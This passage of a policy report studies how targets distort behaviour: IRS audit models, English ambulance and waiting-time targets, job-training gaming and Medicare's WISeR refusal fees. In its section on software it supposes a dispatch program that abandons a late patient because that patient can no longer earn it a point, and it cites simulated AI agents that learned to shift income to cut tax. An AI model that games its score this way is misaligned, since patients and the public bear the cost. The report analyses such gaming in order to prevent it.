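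More recent work casts doubt on the idea that auditing the poor is better value. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, used the IRS's internal accounts and enforcement logs to estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth by income yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, find that face-to-face audits generally make people report more honestly afterwards, while postal audits sometimes have the opposite effect. A return on investment that counts only the money from this year's audits omits these later effects, and so makes postal audits look better than they are.

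### Overclaimed credits or total unpaid tax

Many of the low earners the IRS audits claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of about 31 million low- and middle-income households. The size of the credit depends mainly on earnings and how many children live with the claimant. The IRS has watched these claims closely since 1997, when Republicans in Congress agreed to preserve the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement.

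In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods, and checked the method against voter records in North Carolina. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. By their main calculation, about 70% of the gap came from unequal audit rates among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC).

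The software that selects most of these audits doesn't use race. It is designed to find people who claimed credits they weren't entitled to, and Elzayn and colleagues tested whether that goal could explain the gap. They trained one model to predict overclaimed credits and another to predict all unpaid tax, and had each select the same share of EITC claimants as the IRS did.

| | IRS audits, 2014 | Predicting overclaimed credits | Predicting total unpaid tax |
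|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rate, Black claimants | 3.00% | 2.84% | 0.45% |
| Audit rate, other claimants | 1.04% | 1.09% | 1.71% |
| Unpaid tax found per audit | – | $5,952 | $10,164 |
| Overclaimed credits found per audit | – | $5,144 | $2,174 |
| Audits that find any unpaid tax | – | 89.1% | 90.2% |

The model built to find overclaimed credits came close to reproducing the IRS's actual audit rates, which were higher for Black claimants than for others. Changing the target reversed that gap, so that other claimants were audited at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants. It also increased the unpaid tax found per audit by 71%, without more fruitless audits.

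The two targets direct audits toward different kinds of taxpayer mistake. Someone who wrongly claims a child can gain no more than the credit itself, which was at most $6,143 in 2014, while someone who hides business income can owe any amount. Errors about children are more common among Black claimants, and Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because an unmarried person can't claim a partner's child even if they help support the child. The people who hide the most business income are disproportionately not Black. Some of them appear to qualify for the credit only because they left most of their income off their tax return.

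The choice of target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS could predict overclaimed credits perfectly and chose audits on that basis, it would still audit Black claimants more often, by 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was almost 2 points. Elzayn and colleagues find signs that prediction errors make up part of the difference. For example, the birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack information about the father, which makes it harder for the IRS to confirm the relationship.

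Finding hidden business income takes more work. Elzayn and colleagues put the cost of an audit at about $370 for a claimant with a substantial business and $23 for anyone else. The new target would raise the share of audits that involve such a business from 3% to 93%, so the average cost would rise from about $33 to $345. Across the roughly 408,000 EITC claimants whom the IRS audited, the audits would cost about $130 million more and find an extra $1.7 billion in unpaid tax, before losses from appeals and bad debts.

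If the IRS got no extra money, it could afford only about a tenth as many audits. Each would have to find about $61,000 on average to match the old total, six times what the model found. But the $23 cost estimate for a simple audit looks too low, since the average EITC audit takes five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. Using Elzayn and colleagues' higher cost estimates from the random audits, $264 and $1,111, the break-even point falls to about $22,000. That is still twice what the model found, though the agency could choose only the most promising cases.

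Federal law requires agencies to measure their improper payments, but it doesn't make the IRS put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that the improper payment rate for the EITC rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022. No comparable headline figure draws attention to the business income that EITC claimants hide. An agency under pressure over its improper payments has a reason to look for overclaimed credits, even when it could find more money elsewhere.

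In 2023 the IRS announced that it would study whether it could check more business deductions by post, which would let it pursue total unpaid tax at a lower cost per case. The findings of Beer and colleagues suggest that the study should also track how honestly people report their income in later years.

### When is it cheap to change the metric?

The simulated taxes differed by a few per cent, while the audit models differed by a factor of two or more. This may be partly because a tax applies to everyone, whereas an audit model selects roughly the top 1% of a ranking. Two rankings can agree fairly well overall and still put different people at the top. In the hospital data, the share of selected patients who got a place under every set of weights rose quickly as the programme grew. A government should therefore worry more about the target variable when a scheme reaches 1% of the population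 than when it reaches half.

How much the switch hurt the original goal also varied. For the hospital, predicting illness instead of cost changed the selected patients' share of total costs by less than 5 percentage points, because people with many illnesses tend to have high costs. For the IRS, predicting total unpaid tax meant finding 58% less in overclaimed credits per audit, because false claims about children and hidden business income mostly appear on different people's returns. An official can roughly estimate this loss by ranking the same people by both targets and counting how many appear at the top of both lists.

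That check requires a sample of cases with reliable answers for every target being considered. The hospital had diagnoses as well as bills, and the IRS had its random audits, which made up only about 2% of all audits for 2014. A welfare office that investigates only the kind of fraud it already suspects has no such sample, so its records would make the existing target look like the right one.

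## What happened when governments ran public services by targets?

Governments have judged hospitals, ambulance services, schools and job centres by numbers for decades, so there is a long record of how people respond when their budget or reputation depends on a target. Two of the best-studied cases are English health care after 2000 and American job training in the 1980s and 1990s. In both, staff raised the figures they were judged on. English patients benefited a good deal from this, but the American figures were almost unrelated to how much the trainees gained.

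### Hospital waiting times in England and Wales

In the late 1990s, patients across the United Kingdom waited a long time for hospital treatment. From 2000 the government raised health spending in England sharply, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland followed. Only England also introduced public rankings. Each year from 2001 to 2005, officials gave every hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) between zero and three stars. The rating depended mainly on a few "key targets", mostly for waiting times. Ambulance services joined the scheme in 2002.

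A trust with three stars won praise and more freedom to run itself, while the chief executive of a trust with no stars risked losing their job. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that the health secretary called the 12 zero-star hospitals of 2001 the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their posts. Nurses at one zero-star hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Gwyn Bevan and the political scientist Christopher Hood called this approach "targets and terror".

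Wales also had waiting-time targets, but its government tolerated missed targets and didn't publicize them, and hospitals that failed were commonly thought to get extra money. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research, treats England and Wales as a natural experiment because their funding and goals were broadly similar. By 2002, waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales.

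Bevan helped to develop the star ratings while working for the health inspectorate, so he is not a neutral witness, but other researchers reached a similar result by comparing England with Scotland. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) examined how the share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than 6, 9 or 12 months changed in each country after 2001. The English regime reduced long waits relative to Scotland in both the published and unpublished data, though the size of the difference depended on which data they used.

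England cut the longest permitted wait for planned hospital care from 18 months in 2000 to 12 months in 2003, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*. Moullin's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* (2018) reports that the number of people who had waited over nine months for admission fell from 175,000 in 1997 to 223 in 2004.

Reordering the queue doesn't seem to fully explain how hospitals achieved this. *Space, place and (waiting) time* cites research that found little increase in hospital activity, and concludes that hospitals met the targets by treating the longest waiters ahead of more urgent patients. That alone should have made shorter waits longer, but the University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* reports that they fell too, although the targets didn't cover them. Some urgent patients may still have lost their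 place, since the length of a wait is a poor guide to how ill the person is.

Scotland later caught up with England, which LSE attributes to stronger accountability for meeting targets. This supports the case for sanctions more than another year of English figures would, because a second country changed its system and got a similar result.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

All four UK countries eventually adopted the same ambulance target of reaching 75% of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Only England included it in the star ratings. The table, from Bevan and Hamblin's figures, shows how many of England's 31 ambulance services (32 in the first year) met this standard and two others for less urgent calls.

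| Standard | Role in star ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Minor target until 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last figure in the middle row isn't quite comparable with the others because the target changed during that year. Even without it, performance improved where it was rewarded and stagnated or declined elsewhere, which is close to what the multitask model predicts.

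The Welsh ambulance service was supposed to reach 75% by the end of 2001. When it missed the target, the government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and to 60% in 2005. The service missed those too, even though it spent more per head than rural services in England. Auditors blamed inflexible shifts, old vehicles and poor management. English services with similar problems had fixed them. Moullin argues that ambulance crews never needed a target because they already cared about speed. Welsh crews presumably cared just as much, but they couldn't change the shifts or buy vehicles. Managers could, so the target's main effect may have been on them.

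Not all of the English improvement was real. The health inspectorate plotted how many calls each service had recorded at each response time. The number normally falls gradually as times get longer, but some services had a bump just before eight minutes and a gap just after. To test whether this could be chance, analysts used the calls recorded between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine. Where there was a clear break at eight minutes, the actual number usually fell outside the expected range.

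In about a third of services, staff had "corrected" times by hand. One service's recorded times spiked at every whole minute, but only because people had rounded their entries. The inspectorate estimated that the corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while results had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin therefore conclude that most of the gain was genuine.

They are more worried about what counted as a category A call. Each service used its own definition, and the share of emergency calls in the category varied fivefold between them. A control room could put a call in category A if an ambulance was likely to arrive in time, and in a lower category if not. Staff at many services alleged that this happened, but the inspectorate found hard evidence only once. A later audit found that six of the 31 services had not recorded response times accurately. Control-room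 staff at the Wiltshire service changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors had named the service as one of the worst offenders.

The target was meant to save people whose hearts had stopped. In a Scottish study, only 6% of these patients lived to leave hospital when crews reached them within 14 minutes, and the researchers estimated that this would rise to between 8% and 10% if help arrived within eight or five minutes. But the star ratings did not measure survival. A crew's success depended only on whether it arrived in time, so a crew that saved a patient after arriving a second late had still failed.

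### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) used documents and interviews with senior officials to check whether British targets had led to the three classic types of gaming known from Soviet planning. He found all three.

**Ratchet effects** occur when this year's result sets next year's target. A manager who does very well faces a harder target the next year, and so has a reason to hold something back. England's waiting-time limits probably caused less of this than most targets, because the government announced the steps up to 2005 in advance and a hospital couldn't raise its own future target by doing well. In American job training, officials wanted to show continuous improvement, so centres had a reason to start low and leave room to improve.

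**Threshold effects** occur because a target distinguishes only between those who meet it and those who miss it. A hospital just below the line has a strong reason to treat one more patient in time, but one far above or below it has little reason to change anything. Quinn, Bird and Lilford (2024), in *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service*, tested three targets for this effect. One requires 85% of cancer patients to start treatment within 62 days of referral. In all 13 financial years from 2010–11 to 2022–23, suspiciously many hospitals were right at 85%. For the other two targets, which limit the wait to see a specialist and the wait to start treatment once doctors have decided on it, the study found a statistically clear spike in only three years each.

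The size of the fine can't be the only reason, because hospitals paid £1,000 for each late patient under both treatment targets. Quinn and colleagues suggest that the 62-day target is harder to meet and gives hospitals more chances to intervene along the way. A spike doesn't prove that anyone was harmed, and it could even mean that struggling hospitals worked harder to meet the target. But it does show that managers were paying attention to the deadline. The 62-day spike persisted even though the government suspended the fines during the pandemic.

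**Output distortion** means hitting the target at the expense of something it leaves out. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, so some hospitals kept people waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. Family doctors had to offer an appointment within 48 hours, and some practices managed it by refusing to book any further ahead, so patients couldn't arrange a check-up for the following week. Bristol Eye Hospital cancelled follow-up appointments to make room for new patients, because the target counted only new patients' waits. The clinical director told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 people had lost some of their sight as a result.

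Gaming also occurred in New Zealand, which introduced a six-hour emergency department limit in 2009. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined how it varied over time between four organisations.

### American job training

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 set up what was for years the largest federal training programme for disadvantaged people in the United States. More than 600 local centres offered classroom courses, subsidized work and help with finding a job. Centres were scored mainly on the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme, or 13 weeks later, and on the wages of those with jobs. A centre that beat its standards could receive as much as 20% to 30% on top of its regular budget. It couldn't use the extra money to pay staff bonuses, but it could spend it more freely than the rest of its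 budget.

Centres had up to 90 days after the end of training to report whether a trainee had a job. A centre closed the file at once if the trainee was working on the last day of training, and otherwise waited. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), a book of studies on the programme, includes an estimate by the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke that this practice raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3% without any change in the training.

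The waiting left each centre with a stock of unemployed trainees at the end of the financial year, and it had to decide how many of their files to close before the deadline. If N people have already left the programme, of whom Nₑ had jobs, and the standard is S, the most it can afford to close is:

number of files = Nₑ ÷ S − N

Suppose a centre has a standard of 60%, 180 leavers, 126 of them in work, and 50 unemployed trainees still on its books. It can close 126 ÷ 0.6 − 180 = 30 of those trainees' files and still score exactly 60%, so it keeps the other 20 open until next year. A centre that has already missed its standard should close all 50, because it has lost this year's bonus and starting next year without them improves its chances of the next one. Courty and Marschke found that centres behaved much like this, closing files sooner at the end of the year if they were doing either very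 well or very badly.

The evidence suggests that this manipulation of timing used up time and effort. Centres were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less in earnings, as did people at the centres that manipulated their timing most. Other tricks included enrolling people only after they had found a job, and putting those who couldn't find one in job clubs that didn't lead to work.

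### Did the scores predict what trainees gained?

A trainee's score can differ from what they gained from the programme. Someone who would have found a job anyway scores well but gains nothing. A trainee who goes on to college after a course may earn no wages for a while and be much better off later. To measure the gain, researchers need to know what would have happened without the programme.

JTPA is unusual because researchers could use an experiment to test its scores. The experiment, at 16 centres, randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could use the programme or to one that had to wait 18 months. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith used it in their 2002 paper, *The Performance of Performance Standards*, to check whether groups with higher scores gained more from the programme. They divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by age, education, race and other characteristics,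 then compared each group's average score with its average gain in earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months.

The scores mostly didn't rise with the gains. Of the 32 relationships between them, 20 were negative, including 15 of the 16 for women. No score explained more than about an eighth of the variation in gains between groups. Only one relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level: groups of women with higher wages on leaving the programme gained less employment over 18 months. One or two such results in 32 could easily arise by chance, so the evidence that the scores pointed in the wrong direction is weak. The evidence that they gave managers hardly any useful guidance is much stronger. Measuring after 13 weeks instead of on the last day generally didn't help.

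Courty and Marschke looked for Goodhart's law more directly. They checked whether the connection between a score and the programme's true goal weakened after the score began to affect budgets, and found some evidence that it did.

But at least one crude target helped. In the early years, centres also had to keep down their cost per job placement. Officials dropped this target because they suspected it discouraged longer courses. Centres then offered more classroom vocational training, as officials had hoped, but the average gain in earnings fell because this kind of training raised earnings least. It was also the most expensive kind on offer, so the cost target had been leading centres to offer less of it.

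### What did cream skimming cost?

The usual complaint about JTPA was that centres cream-skimmed, picking people who would find work easily over those who needed more help. Medicine raises the same worry. After New York began publishing heart surgery death rates by hospital and surgeon, reported mortality fell sharply, but some economists found that such reports lead hospitals to turn away the patients who are hardest to treat.

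In job training, there was certainly some selection of people with better job prospects. One study from Tennessee estimated that if eligible people had joined at random, the share who found jobs would have been 61.6% instead of 70.7%. But Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, point out that people with better prospects were also more likely to have heard of the programme and to apply. Staff decisions explained only part of the difference. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers even favoured applicants with poorer prospects, which made their centre look worse.

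Selection only wastes money if the people left out would have gained more. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, lined up the women in the experiment by earnings and compared the trained and untrained groups at each point in the ranking. From the 20th to the 90th percentile, training added a fairly constant $800 or so over 18 months. Below the 20th percentile it added nothing, because those women earned nothing in either group. Choosing a woman at the 70th percentile over one at the 30th therefore cost the programme almost nothing in total earnings, while a rule that reserved places for the bottom fifth would have cost a good deal. (The method assumes that training doesn't change anyone's place in the ranking, which is convenient but hard to check.)

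This makes cream skimming a question of fairness more than efficiency. The extra $800 presumably mattered more to the woman at the 30th percentile. The Green Book's income weights treat a pound as worth more to someone on a low income, so under them the selection that appears to lose nothing here would count as a loss.

### Paying contractors by results

Governments can also write a metric into a contract, so that they pay a supplier only if it achieves the result. Some JTPA centres did this with their own training providers. In Cook County, Illinois, the centre's managers awarded contracts mainly on the basis of a provider's past cost per placement. They also demanded better results from providers than the state demanded of the centre, in case some providers failed.

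In the early 2000s, the Netherlands moved from paying private employment services partly by results to paying some of them only when a client found work. The economists Pierre Koning and Carolyn Heinrich compared clients before and after the change. More of the easy-to-place clients found jobs, though the jobs lasted no longer. Providers sometimes favoured clients who were easier to place, but this had little effect on the overall placement rate. A British pilot that paid team bonuses in public job centres had a similar outcome. Staff placed more people in work, but the quality of the service, which was measured less precisely, hardly changed.

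Paying contractors more for harder cases does little to prevent cream skimming if they still expect to lose money on those cases. Britain's Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid contractors more for getting people with serious barriers into lasting work. By 2014, according to the National Audit Office, contractors planned to spend less than half as much on each person in the harder-to-help groups as they had promised in their bids.

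Outcome contracts have worked better where the payer measured a gain against a comparison group. In a social outcomes contract, often called a social impact bond, investors pay for a service up front and the government repays them if it meets agreed goals. The first began in 2010 at Peterborough prison, where charities supported men who had served short sentences. The contract compared reconvictions among all the men released from the prison on short sentences, whether or not they accepted help, with those of similar prisoners released elsewhere. Investors would get their money back if the number was at least 7.5% lower, and it was 9% lower. Because every man counted, the charities had nothing to gain from choosing the easiest cases. Setting up such a comparison takes time and expertise, which is worth it for a service that costs millions but probably not for a small one.

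### When did targets help?

According to LSE's summary, targets with sanctions work when they accurately measure something important and staff can't easily manipulate them. Its examples are hospital waits and ambulance response times, while it considers the available proxies for policing too poor. The first condition fits the evidence well, since a long wait is itself bad for a patient, whereas having a job on a particular day is only a rough sign that a course was any good.

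The ambulance case fits the second condition less well, since staff in a third of services did manipulate the times. The target probably worked anyway because cheating could raise the figures much less than honest effort could. A service that reached half its urgent calls in time could get to 75% by changing its shifts, but not by altering its records. As a service gets better, it has less room to improve, and the temptation to change the record is strongest in the last few points before the target.

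Publicity also seems to matter, even without financial incentives. In an experiment in Wisconsin that Bevan and Hamblin describe, researchers rated the quality of care at 24 hospitals and publicized the results widely. At a second group of hospitals, only the managers received a report, and a third group got none. The hospitals with public ratings did significantly more to improve. They didn't lose patients to better-rated competitors, or expect to, so their most likely motive was protecting their reputation. In England, concern for reputation can't be separated from chief executives' fear of losing their jobs.

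Strong publicity and sanctions create a strong temptation to cheat, and Bevan and Hamblin argue that targets should include checks against gaming from the start. They suggest pairing ambulance response times with an outcome, such as how often crews restart a patient's heart. If response times improved but that outcome didn't, there would be reason to investigate.

The ambulance service eventually got new targets after a review that began in 2013. By then, dispatchers were sending several vehicles to the same call to be sure that one arrived in time, and one in four turned back before arriving. A paramedic arriving by motorbike also counted as the response, even if the patient needed to go to hospital. According to Moullin, the review gave call handlers more time to assess most calls, timed the arrival of the right vehicle instead of the first one, and added targets for less urgent patients.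 It also set a target that spanned organisations, for 90% of stroke patients to receive clot-busting treatment or a first brain scan within 180 minutes of the emergency call. Heckman and colleagues recommend revising any system of targets regularly in this way, since staff keep learning how to exploit the current one.

### What carries over to software

Threshold effects and output distortion carry over to AI almost unchanged, because they result from the formula rather than anyone's motives. Suppose a dispatch program gets one point for each urgent call that an ambulance reaches within eight minutes. It has one ambulance available and two patients. The first has just called and is seven minutes away. The second has already waited six minutes and is four minutes away, so their total wait would be ten minutes. The program sends the ambulance to the first patient, since the second can no longer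 earn it a point, and it will make the same choice whenever a new call comes in that an ambulance can reach in time. A human dispatcher might send the ambulance to the second patient anyway, out of concern for someone who is still waiting.

Developers can avoid this fairly easily by scoring every minute of delay, with no cut-off. Governments use thresholds partly because the public can understand "75% within eight minutes", but a program can work with a far more complicated score.

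Ratchet effects depend on planning for next year's target, so software that decides each case separately won't produce them, but software that maximizes its score over a longer period might. For example, the simulated workers in *The AI Economist* learned to shift their income between years to pay less tax.

The motives for cheating mostly don't apply to an AI program. It has no career to protect and no fear of bad press, so it has no reason of that kind to alter a recorded time. Its managers and suppliers still have those motives, and they can choose the definitions it uses or the cases it leaves out. The threat to a chief executive's reputation, which was the most effective part of the star ratings, also works only on those people.

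Software applies one rule everywhere. If a single program classified emergency calls, the fivefold variation between services in their use of category A would largely disappear, and their response times would become comparable. But a mistake in the rule would reach every service on the same day, whereas only a third of services changed their times by hand. Caseworkers would also be unable to do what they did in Corpus Christi, where they quietly put the neediest applicants first.

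Past gaming of targets can also distort new software trained on the affected records. A model trained on JTPA files to predict who would be "employed on leaving" would learn partly who found work and partly when centres chose to close their files. Before training a model on figures that once counted towards a target, developers could use the inspectorate's test to check them for a spike.

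## How does the metric shape procurement and suppliers' pay?

When a government buys an AI system, its success metric can appear in four places: the specification of what the supplier must deliver, the scoring weights used to choose the winning bidder, the acceptance tests the system must pass before the government starts using it, and the formula for the supplier's pay.

The specification, choice of bidder, acceptance test and payment terms can each use a different metric. A ministry could specify accurate decisions, pick the cheapest bidder, test only whether the software runs, and pay for each case closed. The supplier would then have most reason to close cases, because its income for the rest of the contract would depend on it.

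### How much do bid weights matter?

Buyers usually mark each bid on several criteria and add up the weighted marks. In Britain, one criterion is social value, meaning wider benefits such as training or jobs for local people. The Cabinet Office's Procurement Policy Note 002, from February 2025, tells central government buyers to give social value at least 10% of the total score in the contracts the note covers. The table shows two invented bids for an AI contract, each marked out of 100.

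| | Price | Quality | Social value | Total at 60/30/10 | Total at 50/30/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 90 | 70 | 40 | **79** | 74 |
| Supplier B | 75 | 80 | 80 | 77 | **77.5** |

At the minimum weight, supplier A wins on price, although B scores twice as high on social value. If quality stays at 30%, social value needs a weight of about 14% for B to win. A compulsory criterion may therefore change few decisions, particularly if bidders make similar promises and get similar marks for them.

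The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to track how well the AI performs and to avoid depending on one vendor. It has no equivalent minimum, so agencies decide how much quality should count against price.

The buyer uses bid weights once, to pick a supplier, and then applies a payment formula to every case. The formula for one large American health pilot is public.

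### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, doctors seldom need approval before treating a patient. They submit a claim afterwards, and regional contractors process and pay it. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year pilot in six states. Doctors in those states can ask for approval before providing certain treatments. If they don't ask, a reviewer examines the claim before Medicare pays it.

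CMS assigned each state's reviews to one technology company: Texas to Cohere Health, New Jersey to Genzeon, Oklahoma to Humata Health, Ohio to Innovaccer, Washington to Virtix Health and Arizona to Zyter. The treatments under review include steroid injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of bones in the neck, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS (2025) says it looked for treatments with published coverage rules and past signs of fraud or waste, and left out those where a delay would put patients at substantial risk.

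CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out the case for the pilot. Waste makes up an estimated 25% of American health spending, and traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors earn more by doing more. CMS already required approval for a few outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment. Medicare's spending on five of them fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. An evaluation of a similar scheme for regular non-emergency ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

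Those results are decent evidence for asking doctors to get permission, but much weaker evidence for WISeR's way of paying reviewers, because the regional contractors who did the reviewing in the earlier schemes had no share in the savings.

CMS expects a company to answer a request within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A clinician must confirm every refusal, but not every approval. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, send in a claim that Medicare will deny, and appeal the denial.

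### What a refusal earns

For each refusal that stands, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the company's pay at:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

- The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid for the whole visit when it covered that treatment in that state over the previous 12 months. It leaves out the patient's own share of the bill.
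- The discount is the share of claims for the treatment in that state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It stands for money the regional contractors would have saved anyway.
- The payment rate of 25% is the same for every treatment and state.
- The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

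If the doctor didn't ask for approval first, the amount on the denied claim replaces the benchmark. (When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot in March 2026, EFF put the companies' share at up to 20%. The guide's figure is 25%.)

Suppose the benchmark for a treatment is $10,000 and the discount is 3%, the figure CMS used as an illustration when it invited applications. A company with a full quality score earns:

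$10,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 1 = $2,425

The company earns nothing for an approval. Suppose also that a refusal costs it $100 more than an approval, for the clinician's time and handling resubmissions. Its expected earnings then depend on how likely the doctor is to get the refusal reversed.

| Chance of reversal | Expected fee for refusing | After the extra $100 | Fee for approving |
|---|---|---|---|
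| 0% | $2,425 | $2,325 | $0 |
| 20% | $1,940 | $1,840 | $0 |
| 50% | $1,213 | $1,113 | $0 |
| 90% | $243 | $143 | $0 |
| 96% | $97 | −$3 | $0 |

On these figures, a company earns more by refusing a request than by approving it as long as the chance of reversal is below about 96%. A company that loses an appeal returns its fee but pays no fine on that case, so it risks little by refusing a doubtful request. Adding a fine equal to the fee would lower that threshold to about 48%.

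Appeals alone would rarely change the calculation, because a doctor can't appeal until after giving the treatment and having the claim denied. If one doctor in ten took that risk, half of them appealed and four-fifths of the appeals succeeded, appeals would reverse only 4% of refusals. The expected fee would fall by $97. Resubmitting the request with better evidence is safer for a doctor and probably more common.

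The fee also rises with the price of the treatment. With the same discount, a company earns $121 for refusing a $500 injection and $6,063 for refusing a $25,000 implant, although a clinician is unlikely to need fifty times as long to assess the implant.

The regional contractors have no such stake, because Medicare pays them what their reviews cost, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A $60 review brings in $60 whether the contractor approves or refuses. This removes the financial reason to refuse, but also the financial reason to look for waste. An earlier GAO report found that fewer than 1% of claims get a manual review. Paying reviewers a share of the savings gives them a reason to look, and costs Medicare nothing when they find nothing. Medicare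 pays some auditors a share of the overpayments they recover, but they review bills it has already paid, so a mistaken finding can't stop the patient from having the treatment.

### What the formula counts as a saving

The benchmark counts the whole cost of a refused treatment as money saved, even though a patient who can't have an injection may need painkillers or an operation instead. CMS has said it may monitor the use of such alternatives, but the formula doesn't subtract their cost. If refusing a $10,000 treatment led to $8,000 of other care, Medicare would save $2,000 and still owe the company $2,425.

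The discount is also too small, which gives the companies too much credit. Suppose doctors make 1,000 requests for a treatment and the regional contractors would have denied 30 of them. The company refuses 200, including those 30, so it adds 170 refusals. The formula takes 3% off each refusal and credits the company with 194. At $2,500 per refusal, Medicare overpays by $60,000. The error arises because the companies refuse the requests that the contractors were most likely to deny. It matters less for treatments that the contractors rarely denied.

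The company earns nothing from savings that come from doctors' better habits. If doctors stop proposing a useless operation because they know a reviewer will look at it, Medicare saves the full price, but the company has no refusal to be paid for. CMS requires the companies to educate doctors about the rules and suggest suitable alternatives, but a company that did this well would reduce its own income.

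A company may refuse a request because of a technical error or a missing document, and CMS doesn't exclude such refusals from payment. If the doctor never corrects the request, the company can collect the same fee as it would for stopping a useless operation. The hypothetical benefits office that sent automatic letters to people with incomplete claims saved money in much the same way.

### The safeguards

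CMS knew that the fee could encourage wrongful refusals. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists protections against them, including review by clinicians, audits, a limit of one payment per patient and treatment, and recovery of the fee after a successful appeal.

A clinician with the right licence has to confirm that a refused request fails Medicare's rules. This should catch obvious mistakes by the software. But the clinicians work for the companies that earn the fees, and EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions. The check's protection depends on how long clinicians have for each case and how often they overrule the software. CMS could easily publish both figures.

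The audits check whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, and the results count towards the quality score along with timeliness. The financial penalty for a low score is weak. A company that fell from the top band to the bottom, even to zero points, would lose 10% of its fees, which it could recover by refusing about 11% more requests. CMS can also withhold payment altogether, demand a plan to fix the problems, or remove a company from the pilot, and those powers probably worry the companies more than losing 10% of their fees.

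The limit of one payment stops a company from earning three fees by refusing the same request three times. CMS argues that it also encourages accurate first decisions, because the company bears the cost of every resubmission. This argument holds for cheap treatments but is weaker when a resubmission costs perhaps $50 to handle and the fee is over $2,000. The limit lasts only 120 days. After that, a new request counts as a first request, so refusing it can earn a second fee. If the company approves the new request instead, it still keeps the first fee.

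Recovering the payment after an appeal removes a company's profit from a wrong refusal, but only if someone appeals. CMS may also pay a company half its projected earnings for a quarter in advance, before the quality score is ready or the resubmission period has ended. It settles the difference later.

From July 2026, a doctor who submits at least ten requests and gets 90% of them approved becomes exempt from the reviews for at least a year. This spares good doctors a lot of paperwork and saves the companies the cost of reviewing requests they would approve anyway. The exemption also creates a threshold like those in English hospital targets. A doctor with 20 requests becomes exempt with 18 approvals but not with 17, so one extra refusal can preserve a company's chance to earn fees on that doctor's future patients. No public evidence shows a company refusing requests for this reason, but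 CMS could check by looking for an unusual number of doctors just below 90%.

### The first year

The companies had little time to prepare. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency announced their names on 6 November 2025, eight weeks before the launch. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it hadn't had time to test the whole process with doctors. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the system was ready. CMS still launched on schedule, although the warning had given it the kind of information that an acceptance test is supposed to provide.

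Within weeks, CMS was sending warning letters to four of the six companies. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the letters, which CMS released in October because of EFF's lawsuit.

| Company | Letter (2026) | What CMS found | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
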